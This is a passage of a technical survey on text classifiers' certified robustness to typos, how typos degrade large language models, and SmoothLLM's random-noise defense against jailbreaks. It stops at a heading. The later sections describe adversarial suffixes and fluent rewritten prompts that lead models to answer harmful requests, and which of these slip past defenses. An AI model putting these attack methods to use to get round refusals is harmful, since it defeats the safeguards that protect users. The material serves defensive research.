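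The same formula covers insertions and deletions because they are less harmful than substitutions. In the example, one substitution leaves the winner with at least 85% of the vote. If the attacker inserts a word, 90% of the random copies drop it and vote as before, so the winner keeps at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. If the attacker deletes a word, the winner keeps at least (0.95 − 0.1)/0.9 = 94.4%. The defense therefore only needs to delete words when it makes the random copies, even though the attacker can use all three kinds of edit.

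Nobody can compute *μ* exactly for a long text, because a text of *n* words has 2<sup>n</sup> possible copies. The system samples some of them and calculates a lower confidence bound, a value that *μ* probably exceeds. If 3,800 of 4,000 copies produce the winning answer, the 95% lower bound is about 94.4%, and the radius is still five. The certificate is correct with at least 95% probability, whereas a proof by intervals is certain.

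The deletion rate also limits the radius. Even if every copy votes the same way, the formula gives at most log(1/2)/log *p*, which is three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90%, and 13 at 95%. A larger radius requires deleting more of the text, which leaves the classifier with less information.

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where the input is a program and edits are counted in bytes. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowered clean accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, one less than the maximum for that rate, and certified accuracy at 128 bytes was 91%. These radii are large in absolute terms but small relative to program size, with a median of about 0.06% of the file.

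### Deleting words from text

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to text, with RoBERTa as the classifier. In the experiments, the unit of editing is a word, meaning anything between two spaces. The method could delete characters instead, but they did not test this.

They also extended the formula to more than two classes. Let *μ*′ be an upper bound on the vote share of the runner-up. The attacker can lower the winner's share by at most 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup> and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the radius is the whole part of

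log(1 − (*μ* − *μ*′)/2) / log *p*

With a deletion rate of 90%, and with 70% of the votes for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the certified radius is three edits. It would be only two if the winner had to keep half of all votes.

The table shows their results at the best of three deletion rates for each dataset.

| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, plain RoBERTa | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius in words |
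|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

Spam emails and film reviews are about the same length, but their results are very different. Signs of spam tend to appear throughout an email, so a tenth of the words is usually enough to recognize it as spam. The sentiment of a review can depend on one word, such as "not", which is usually missing from a copy with 90% of the words deleted.

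A radius measured in words also covers typos. Any misspelling inside a word, including one with homoglyphs, replaces that word with another string and counts as one edit, however many letters change. Adding a space inside a word counts as two edits, because it changes one word and inserts another. A radius of six words therefore covers any misspellings in up to six words, or any three single-character edits anywhere in the text.

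The main drawback is the amount of computation. CERT-ED runs RoBERTa on 1,000 copies of the text to choose an answer and on another 4,000 to estimate the radius. The guarantee applies only to the vote over these copies, so a developer who runs RoBERTa only once to save time loses the guarantee. The classifier also needs training on texts with deleted words.

### Limiting the effect of each edit

LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, finds the certified radius in a single run. Let *g* be the margin, the difference between the winning class's score and another class's score. If a proof shows that a single character edit can change this margin by at most *G*, then changing the answer to that other class takes at least *g*/*G* edits. The certified radius is the smallest *g*/*G* over all the other classes, rounded down. *G* is called a Lipschitz constant,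 a bound on how fast an output can change.

LipsLev calculates *G* one layer at a time for a convolutional network, which slides filters along the text and adds up their responses:

1. **Character vectors.** An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a substitution exchanges one vector for another. The change is at most the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between two vectors, whichever is larger.
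2. **Filters.** The sizes of the filter weights limit how much the filters can magnify this change.
3. **Scores.** The final weights limit how much the change in the filter responses can affect the margin.

The product of the three limits is *G*. If the character vectors can change by at most 2, the filters magnify a change by at most 3 and the final weights by at most 0.5, then *G* is 3. A margin of 7 gives a radius of two edits. Another layer of filters with a limit of 3 would raise *G* to 9 and reduce the radius to zero, unless the margin grew as well. As with intervals, the calculation assumes the largest possible change at every layer, even if no real edit causes that much change at all of them.

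The Levenshtein distance applies only to strings of symbols, so the proof needs a related measure for the sequences of vectors inside the network. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its magnitude to the total, and replacing a vector adds the distance between the old one and the new one. This lets LipsLev handle edits that change the length of the text.

With ordinary training, *G* is far too large to certify predictions. On short film reviews, networks trained this way reached clean accuracies of 86% to 89%, but *G* was between 129 and 2,850, and certified accuracy was zero. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by its limit during training, which keeps *G* at or below 1. This lowered clean accuracy on the same reviews to between 63% and 67%, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the more common label.

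The table below shows the version of LipsLev with the highest certified accuracy on each dataset. For one edit, trying every possibility gives the exact robust accuracy. Doing the same for two edits would take too long, so the table instead gives accuracy under Charmer, the attack from the section on training. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Clean | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
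|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake news | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

On news topics, LipsLev certified 38.80% of articles at distance one, although the network was robust on 62.07%. LipsLev therefore failed to certify more than a third of the robust articles. At distance two, robust accuracy is only known to lie between 13.93% and 46.47%. The bounds were much closer together on fake news, but that test used only 50 articles.

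Speed is the main advantage. A certificate for a news article took about a hundredth of a second, while trying every single edit took 29 seconds.

### Comparing the guarantees

All three methods have results on AG-News, but they prove different things.

| | Interval bounds | CERT-ED | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Small convolutional network | RoBERTa; works with any classifier | Convolutional network with one layer of filters |
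| Edits covered | Substitutions by neighboring keys | Any word insertion, deletion or substitution | Any character insertion, deletion or substitution |
| Clean accuracy | 87.6% | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Robustness | 87.1% for two edits (exact figure) | Median radius of two words | Certified accuracy of 38.8% for one edit, 13.9% for two |
| Cost per text | Up to 722 first-layer runs and two passes through the rest | 5,000 runs | One run |

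The gap between 87.1% and 38.8% comes partly from the choice of edits. A news article has at most 722 one-edit variants when edits are limited to neighboring keys, but up to 85,686 when any character can be inserted, deleted or replaced.

The LipsLev researchers adapted interval bounds to this larger set of edits. The adapted method took 32 seconds per article, slightly longer than trying every edit, and worked only for one edit. It certified 29.10% of news articles, fewer than LipsLev, but 61.50% of long film reviews, almost twice as many as LipsLev. The comparison somewhat favors LipsLev because the networks were trained with a method designed for it. Training them for narrow intervals would have been too slow with so many variants.

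### Certificates for transformers since late 2025

Interval bounds and LipsLev, in the forms above, do not cover transformers. According to *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, tokenizers are one obstacle, because a proof would have to bound how much one character edit can change the tokens. Attention is another, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial from October 2026, still describes LipsLev as a first step in applying the Lipschitz approach to language.

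Random deletion already works with transformers, and newer work has improved its radii. In *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), the deletion rate depends on the length of the text. A fixed rate of 90% leaves five words of a 50-word email and 100 words of a 1,000-word one, although 100 is probably more than the classifier needs. AdaptDel keeps roughly the same number of words in both, subject to a minimum deletion rate. If it keeps 23 words of the long email, the deletion rate is 97.7%. A fixed rate that high would allow a radius of up to 29 words, compared with six at 90%. The proof is harder for AdaptDel because inserting or deleting a word also changes the deletion rate.

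A second version, AdaptDel+, chooses the number of words to keep separately for each range of lengths. The table compares it with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate. (The main results table in *AdaptDel* has the wrong dataset names on some rows; the names here follow the matching clean accuracies elsewhere in the paper.)

| Task | Clean accuracy, CERT-ED | Clean accuracy, AdaptDel+ | Mean radius, CERT-ED | Mean radius, AdaptDel+ |
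|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 97.81% | 96.93% | 5.03 | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 98.20% | 95.09% | 4.94 | 10.69 |
| Film reviews | 88.26% | 88.06% | 2.35 | 2.77 |

The radius more than doubled for spam and unreliable news but hardly changed for film reviews. AdaptDel+ took about two seconds per text on a powerful graphics processor, while CERT-ED took three to five seconds on these tasks.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, apply smoothing to large language models, but only for attackers who substitute words. A language model first picks out the most important words. The system then replaces a random selection of these with synonyms, discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, and takes a vote. If the shortened text has *n* words and each copy keeps *s* of them, then *d* substitutions can change a class's vote share by at most

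*γ* (1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*))

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. The part in parentheses is the chance that a copy keeps at least one altered word. With ten words, two of them kept and one altered, it is 20%. The factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, stands for how stable the synonym step is. A lower value gives larger radii, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the value chosen for *γ*.

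The certificate applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where one changed word could lead the language model to pick a different set of important words. Unless a separate proof rules this out, the stated radius doesn't hold for the full text.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to systems that combine text with continuous data, whose values can change by tiny amounts. The attacker can alter both, but in the text can only substitute a limited number of tokens or add a suffix of limited length. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a substitute for the CERT-ED certificate against insertions that takes less computation. The substitute sometimes accepts a text that the full certificate would not, and its guarantee limits how often this happens on average, not for each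 text.

All of these certificates cover only a choice among fixed answers or a score. Free-form replies are harder to cover. The bound for SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, applies only to the probability that it stops an attack, and it relies on an assumption about how easily changing characters breaks that attack.

### Readable text outside the radius

A certified radius is usually much smaller than the number of edits a reader can tolerate. The students in Rayner and colleagues' experiment read sentences with swapped letters in about 40% of the words. That rate would affect 91 words in a 228-word email, while CERT-ED's median radius for spam is six.

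Better proofs can't close this gap completely, because edit distance ignores meaning. "I liked it" and "I hated it" are one word apart. If a classifier had a certified radius of one word on the first sentence, it would have to give the second the same answer and so be wrong about one of them. More generally, if two texts with different correct answers are *d* edits apart and a model is right about both, their certified radii must add up to less than *d*. Otherwise some string would lie within both radii, and the model would have to give it two different answers. "Liked" and "hated" are three character edits apart, so at least one of the two sentences has a radius of one character or less.

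Long texts usually allow larger radii, since reversing the meaning of a whole article takes more edits than reversing that of a short sentence. LipsLev's results fit this pattern. The news articles it certified at distance one averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for those it could not certify.

A text that can't be certified may still withstand an attack. Huang and colleagues attacked CERT-ED with DeepWordBug, which edits characters in the words that matter most to the classifier, and didn't limit the attack to the certified radius. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset.

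| Task | Plain RoBERTa | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 43.5% | 56.9% |
| Film reviews | 30.0% | 49.9% |
| Spam | 80.2% | 94.3% |
| Unreliable news | 78.5% | 93.3% |
| Satirical news | 61.4% | 81.8% |

DeepWordBug had access to the confidence of the whole voting system, so the test accounted for the defense. But each attack had only ten minutes and counted as a failure if it ran out of time. Attacking CERT-ED is slow because every attempt requires a vote, here over 100 copies, so an attacker with more time might do better.

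## Typos in large language models and attempts to repair them

Certificates hardly cover a chatbot's free-form replies, so large language models mostly rely on what they learned in training. That gives them some protection, because web text is full of misspellings and a capable model can use the words around a typo to infer the intended word. Even so, typos in a tenth of the words lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, by about nine points in one set of tests, and most attempts to repair the text either failed or did harm.

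### Recovering a word from its spelling

*Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) tested whether models can restore a damaged word with no sentence around it, a task it calls Adversarial Word Recovery. The study damaged 7,911 English words in nine ways. Three keep the word's sound, three imitate typing errors, and three use look-alikes, such as an Arabic-script digit for the "v" in "antivaxxers". Five people also tried to restore 500 damaged words each.

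The table shows the percentage of words restored. The models saw no examples of damaged words beforehand.

| Who or what restored the words | Sound-alike spellings | Typos | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.3 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| GNU Aspell, a spell checker | 65.8 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.9 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| PaLM 2 | 73.5 | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 62.7 | 53.6 | 42.3 |
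| Llama 2 70B | 56.6 | 54.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2 | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7 | 47.8 | 32.3 |

These models date from 2023, and GPT-4 already did better than people on typos and look-alike characters. The open models were close to people on typos but at least 20 points behind on look-alikes. Size explains part of the difference between models. The tokenizer can't explain the 12-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on look-alikes, because both use the same one. Moffett and Dhingra couldn't rule out that the companies normalize text before passing it to their models.

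They then put damaged words back into research paper abstracts and asked three open models to restore them. With look-alikes, context helped Llama 2 13B restore 74% of the words, up from 57%. With context, it restored 92% of the words it had already recovered from spelling alone, but only 50% of the others. Mistral 7B restored only 36% of the words it had not recovered from spelling alone. Context helped, but these models depended heavily on spelling. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about scrambled words, and finds that models give more attention to a word's form as the scrambling gets worse.

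Restoring altered words can also help with moderation. When look-alike characters appeared in half the words of online comments, the chance that Mistral 7B ranked an offending comment above a harmless one fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Moffett and Dhingra raised it to 0.77 by having a small byte-level model restore every word with unusual characters. They had trained that model on the same kinds of look-alikes, and it restored 79% of words containing them. When they trained it only on typos and sound-alike spellings, it restored about 22%.

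### Typos in whole questions

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models in 12 languages. Their program imitates typists by using the keyboard layout of each language, swapping only letters typed by different hands, and putting more typos in long words. In six of the seven languages they checked, people found its typos more natural than random ones.

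With one typo for every ten words, larger models usually lost a smaller share of their score. Gemma 3 lost 9.9% with 1 billion parameters and 3.7% with 12 billion, and OLMo 2 lost 9.5% at its smallest size and 4.3% at its largest. Qwen3 showed no such trend, losing 5.7% at both its smallest and largest sizes. Training the models to follow instructions raised their scores, but neither this training nor adding worked examples to the prompt made them more robust.

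Language mattered at least as much as model size. Qwen3 lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali, while Gemma 3 gained slightly in English and lost 11.9% in Russian. Each written syllable in Korean combines several letters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong letters still hurt two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, more than missing spaces did. *LANTERN* (2026), which tests mostly small models, finds that robustness depends on the model and the dataset, and that larger models are not always more robust.

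### GPT-5.4 and open models from 2024 to 2026

Zhu and colleagues measured larger losses in August 2026. They altered one character in 10% of the words, through either a key slip or a swap of neighboring letters. Their four benchmarks cover yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), practical common sense (PIQA), choosing plausible endings (HellaSwag) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). They tested GPT-5.4 with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. The table gives accuracy in percent.

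| Benchmark | No reasoning, clean | Key slips | Swaps | Reasoning, clean | Key slips | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Reasoning made the average loss from key slips about 1.6 times as large. Zhu and colleagues suggest that, over a long chain of reasoning, the model builds on an early misreading instead of correcting it. But each benchmark had only 100 questions, and under key slips the results with and without reasoning differed by 23 correct answers out of 400. Reasoning helped on PIQA, and swaps appeared to improve the HellaSwag score by three points without reasoning, which gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance.

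The tests of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are more reliable because they used 1,000 questions per benchmark and three random draws. Qwen3.5-9B was the most accurate of the four on clean text. Its mathematics score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with key slips and to 56.9% with swaps, but was still 84.0% with inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". The larger Llama 3.3 70B lost 13 points on mathematics with swaps but only one with key slips.

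### Is the damage due to fragments or to length?

A typo that splits a word into more tokens also makes the prompt longer. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 mathematics problems, comparing typos with neutral padding that added the same number of tokens.

| Text | Average tokens | Original tokens kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 59 | 100% | 69.4% |
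| Fillers | 63 | 99% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 99% | 66.2% |
| Key slips | 62 | 92% | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 92% | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation causes the drop in performance, but this experiment gives little support for that. The model scored two points lower (ten problems) with key slips than with padding, and it scored higher with swaps than with padding, even though swaps caused just as much fragmentation. The results also disagree with the main tests, where the same model at the same typo rate fell to 51.8% under key slips and 42.0% under swaps. A different choice of problems may explain some of this, but the 26-point difference for swaps is too large to be due to chance alone.

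Their better evidence comes from 4,160 cases in which a model had answered correctly before typos were added. New errors were more common when the typos caused more fragmentation, even after adjusting for the number of added tokens. But the typo rate ranged from 5% to 30%, so heavily fragmented prompts usually also had more damaged words. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* offers indirect support. In its experiments, the performance of very different models declines at nearly the same rate when whole words are missing, but at different rates under character errors, which each tokenizer splits differently.

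But fragmentation alone is not enough to cause errors. In another test with Llama 3.3 70B, typical scanning errors fragmented the mathematics problems about three times as much as swaps did, yet accuracy was 93% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues say this is because scanning errors produce pieces that are familiar to the model, while swaps produce unfamiliar ones.

### Attention and token content

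In a transformer's attention step, each position takes information from other positions in proportions that add up to one. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to damaged tokens. With swaps in 10% of the words, it was 10% for Llama 3.1 8B and 31% for Qwen3.5-9B. In one mathematics problem, a few mistyped keys raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The fragments received 67% of the attention in the layers examined, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

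Zhu and colleagues call this attention diversion. Trying to fix it by making the model ignore the fragments lowered accuracy on mathematics by up to 31 points, apparently because the model needs the fragments to work out the intended word.

They then tested whether the problem is where the model looks or what it finds there. They ran each mathematics problem with and without swaps and matched up the token positions. In one version, they copied the attention scores from the clean run into the damaged run. In another, they replaced the vectors of the damaged tokens with those of the original ones. A third version did both. They measured success as the share of lost accuracy recovered:

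(accuracy after the change − accuracy with typos) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

A value of 100% means full recovery, and a negative value means that the change did further harm.

| Model | Points lost to swaps | Clean attention only | Clean content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | +45% |
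| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Restoring attention alone made every model worse, although the effect for Mistral could be due to chance. Restoring content alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both worked much better than the separate results would suggest, and recovered about half to two-thirds of the loss in three models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage attention and content together, and that correct attention is useful only when it leads to the correct content.

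Qwen, the newest of the four models, does not fit this account well, because restoring both lowered its score by another seven points. That result is uncertain because each cell has only 100 problems and Qwen had lost only 14 points to begin with. The other models also have wide confidence intervals, such as 9% to 79% for Gemma. The restored runs kept the longer, damaged sequence, so even restoring both only approximated the clean text.

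### Why numbers matter so much

The amount of attention that typos divert doesn't predict which tasks they harm most. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos diverted less attention on mathematics problems than on yes-or-no questions but caused several times the loss. The difference seems to depend on whether the rest of the prompt can supply the information that the typo destroyed.

A misspelled "marbles" is easy to guess from the rest of a problem about marbles. But if swapping two digits turns "48 marbles" into "84 marbles", nothing looks wrong, and the original number usually appears nowhere else in the problem. Among mathematics problems that a model had solved without typos, it got 77% wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it didn't.

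Zhu and colleagues also used problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in an irrelevant part of equal length.

Some of the measured loss therefore comes from typos that change the numbers in a problem, rather than from a failure to read typos. A model that correctly solves the altered problem about 84 marbles gets no credit, and neither would a careful person. Liu and colleagues avoided this by leaving numbers alone, which may be one reason their losses were smaller. But damaged numbers can't explain all of the loss, because Gemma 3's score on mathematics still fell from about 48% to 33% with numbers protected and four typos for every ten words.

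### Familiar questions with almost every character changed

Language models appeared much more robust in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots, so they replaced characters with look-alikes. ChatGPT and Gemini could still prove that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational, even when nearly every character of the question had changed and people found it hard to read.

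The question was probably in the models' training data, since it is a standard textbook exercise and the models restored the word "rational" when the researchers deleted it from "nonzero rational number". The evidence for this robustness is a few demonstrations on famous questions, not accuracy measured over many new ones.

Alexander and colleagues then exploited the models' memory of a well-known puzzle, in which the solver has to measure out four gallons with jugs that hold eight, five and three gallons. They changed the eight to a six, written with a look-alike character that people can read but the models could not identify when asked about it. Given the altered puzzle, Gemini solved the original one with the eight-gallon jug.

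The same approach worked on all 69 text-only homework questions the researchers tried, in an average of 1.54 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.67 for Gemini. They altered an average of about three characters per attempt. In at least one case they altered none, so the look-alike characters can't have caused every error. More look-alikes sometimes helped the model. When a sum contained four copies of a strange "7", ChatGPT read them all as π and carried out the rest of the calculation consistently. With one copy, it guessed the symbol was a 1 and solved the textbook problem instead.

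These results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues. A model can restore a heavily damaged question if it has seen the original many times, but it can fail when a single number is changed if that number is new and appears only once. A defender can repair a look-alike "6" with a normalization table that contains it, because the character still identifies the digit, but a table cannot be used to detect that "84" was originally "48".

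### Repairing the text before the model answers

Zhu and colleagues tested several repairs on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 questions per condition. The table converts their results into accuracy in percent.

| Repair | BoolQ, key slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, key slips | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 | 65 | 67 |
| Spell checker | 76 | 72 | 67 | 63 |
| Warning about typos in the prompt | 58 | 65 | 61 | 60 |
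| Model corrects the text itself | 13 | 11 | 73 | 67 |
| Clean text, for comparison | 83 | 83 | 81 | 81 |

The spell checker slightly improved scores with key slips and slightly lowered them with swaps, which it sometimes turned into the wrong dictionary word, but these differences amount to one to four questions. Asking the model to correct the text recovered half of the loss on mathematics with key slips, but it lowered the BoolQ score to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions were about. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the low score suggests that many replies no longer contained a usable answer.

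A stronger corrector, Llama 3.3 70B, did less harm but helped in only one of four conditions. Its rewrites raised accuracy on BoolQ with key slips from 72% to 80%, about the same as on clean text, and left accuracy unchanged in the other three conditions.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, has produced more mixed results. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics problems from 42% to 90% on clean text and from 40% to 70% on text with swaps. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that the loss from typos grew from 2 points to 20, but the prompt still added 30 points on the text with typos. On the other three benchmarks, it gave no consistent advantage.

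### Finding damaged words is easier than restoring them

The last repair method looked for damaged words and changed only those. Its detector used three signs of damage: the word is rare, a small language model assigns it a low probability, or the tokenizer splits it into unusually many pieces. Zhu and colleagues scored the detector with F1, which is 1 only if it flags every damaged word and nothing else. The detector scored 0.77 to 0.81 with all three signs and 0.70 to 0.75 with the number of pieces alone.

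The program then replaced each flagged word with the most frequent dictionary word within two edits. A more cautious version allowed only one edit and left the word alone if it found no good candidate. The two versions restored 67% and 70% of the damaged words, with a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. Neither noticeably damaged clean text, but neither helped with swaps. Across four models and two benchmarks, none of the eight results improved significantly and one got significantly worse. Zhu and colleagues blame the wrong repairs, which can do more harm than the typos they replace, as with other spelling correctors.

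This method also can't detect a changed number, because the new number is short, common and correctly formed. Replacing the damaged tokens with the originals fully restored accuracy, but that amounts to giving the model the clean question, so the result is weak evidence of what a real corrector could do.

Language models sometimes detect typos without being told to look for them. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) put typos into 100 legal exam questions to imitate the writing of people who go to court without a lawyer. GPT-4.1-nano began several answers by pointing out a likely typo, although its instructions were to give only the answer. Accuracy still generally fell for this model and two other small OpenAI models.

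A model can ask for clarification when it can't tell what the writer meant. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an Arabic language model of the same name that was trained on questions with recoverable misspellings, such as missing dots on Arabic letters, so that it would answer the intended question. Its developers also prepared 10,000 prompts with ambiguous misspellings to teach it to ask for clarification, but left them out of the final training. Even a model trained to ask would have no reason to do so when a typo leaves a plausible question, as with the mistyped number in "84 marbles".

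### Typos chosen to change a decision

All of these tests placed typos at random, so they estimate the harm from careless typing rather than from an attack. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares the two on Laya, a model that chooses from fixed options. Random typos in a tenth of the words lowered its accuracy by a few points. When a search picked the most harmful typos, one edit changed 27.5% of 200 decisions on Portuguese text, two changed 59% and three changed 77.5%. Those figures are for a version with extra training on the task. In the version its developers had released, one typo changed the decision in 69% of cases.

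Even the small loss of accuracy from random typos can matter if a system acts automatically whenever the model is confident. The audit used clean text to set a confidence threshold above which 95% of decisions would be correct. With typos, fewer than 95% of the decisions above that threshold were correct, because the model made some of the new errors with high confidence.

None of these studies ran such a search on GPT-5.4 or tested the strongest models of late 2026. The losses from random typos show that GPT-5.4 had a weakness, but not how far an attacker could exploit it or whether newer models still have it.

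## Randomly changing characters in prompts to disrupt jailbreaks

Typos make a language model's answers worse, but a defender can also use them to disrupt jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks end in a suffix, a string of apparent nonsense that a program has optimized to make the model comply.

Such a suffix is usually more fragile than an ordinary sentence, because it may depend on an exact sequence of characters. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) bases a defense on this difference. Like the smoothing certificates for classifiers, it takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the input, but the vote decides whether a chatbot answers or refuses.

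### A vote over noisy copies

SmoothLLM handles each prompt in five steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt.
2. Alter *q*% of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the language model on every copy.
4. Judge whether each response is jailbroken.
5. If more than half of the responses are jailbroken, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others at random.

The defender chooses one of three kinds of edit for step 2. An insertion adds a random character after each chosen position. A "swap" replaces each chosen character with a random one, rather than exchanging neighboring letters. A patch replaces an unbroken run of characters. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or where the suffix starts.

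In step 5, the system sometimes returns a response it has judged to be jailbroken. It has to be able to do this because the judge in the main tests was very simple. This judge counted any response without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as jailbroken, including helpful answers to ordinary questions. In effect, the system takes a vote among the copies on whether to answer or refuse.

### When the vote helps

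Let *α* be the probability that the model is not jailbroken by a single altered copy. If the copies are altered independently, the probability that the defense stops the attack is

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*<sup>t</sup> (1 − *α*)<sup>N−t</sup>

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies from *N*, and the sum runs from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*. Each term is the probability that exactly *t* copies are safe. The sum starts at half because a tie counts as safe.

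With ten copies and *α* = 0.8, the defense stops the attack 99.4% of the time. With *α* = 0.4, it stops the attack only 37% of the time, which is worse than using a single copy. Voting increases the chance of whichever outcome is more likely on each copy, so it helps only if the noise defeats the attack on most copies.

To calculate *α*, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k*-unstable. This means that the jailbreak fails whenever at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed, and works whenever fewer have. The calculation then comes down to how many of the random edits land in the suffix. Let the prompt have *m* characters, *m*<sub>S</sub> of them in the suffix, and let *M* be the number of characters that the defense replaces. The probability that exactly *i* of the replacements fall in the suffix is

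C(*m*<sub>S</sub>, *i*) C(*m* − *m*<sub>S</sub>, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*)

and *α* is the sum of these probabilities for all *i* from *k* upward. (The paper's own formula has C(*M*, *i*) as its first factor, apparently a misprint, since the probabilities would then not add up to one.) A small correction is needed because a random replacement has a 1% chance of being the same character as before.

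The attack prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. For a prompt of that length and ten copies, the formulas give these results:

| *k* | Copy is safe, *q* = 5% | Attack stopped, *q* = 5% | Copy is safe, *q* = 10% | Attack stopped, *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 51.4% | 65.6% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.9% | under 0.1% | 79.5% | 99.3% |

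At *q* = 5%, the defense replaces eight characters. A suffix with *k* = 8 fails only if at least eight of its characters change, so all eight replacements must land in it, and the defense is almost useless. Doubling *q* to 10% makes the defense almost perfect. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on *k*, a property of the attack that the defender can't control. Certificates for classifiers don't require an assumption about *k*.

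### Results from 2023

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Llama 2 and Vicuna, another open model from 2023, using suffixes optimized against the undefended models. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, with only two copies and *q* = 10%.

| Model | No defense | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0 | 19.1 | 13.9 | 39.8 |
| Llama 2 | 52.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 11.0 |

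Two copies do well partly because a tie counts as a refusal, so the attack has to succeed on both. Patches worked less well than the other edits, probably because a patch can miss the suffix altogether. With more than six copies and enough swaps, the attack's success rate fell below 1% on both models.

Some of the remaining successes were probably not real jailbreaks. When the noise was heavy, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal phrase.

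The defense was less effective against fluent prompts, which a second language model produces by rewriting the harmful request until the target complies. On another benchmark, SmoothLLM lowered the average success rate of these attacks over four models from 53% to 21%, but on Vicuna only from 82% to 47%. A defense that needs much less computation, rejecting prompts to which a language model assigns a very low probability, did just as well against suffixes. It lowered their average success rate from 24% to 0.5%, compared with 0.75% for SmoothLLM. But it lowered the success rate of fluent prompts only to 36%.

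### What the noise costs

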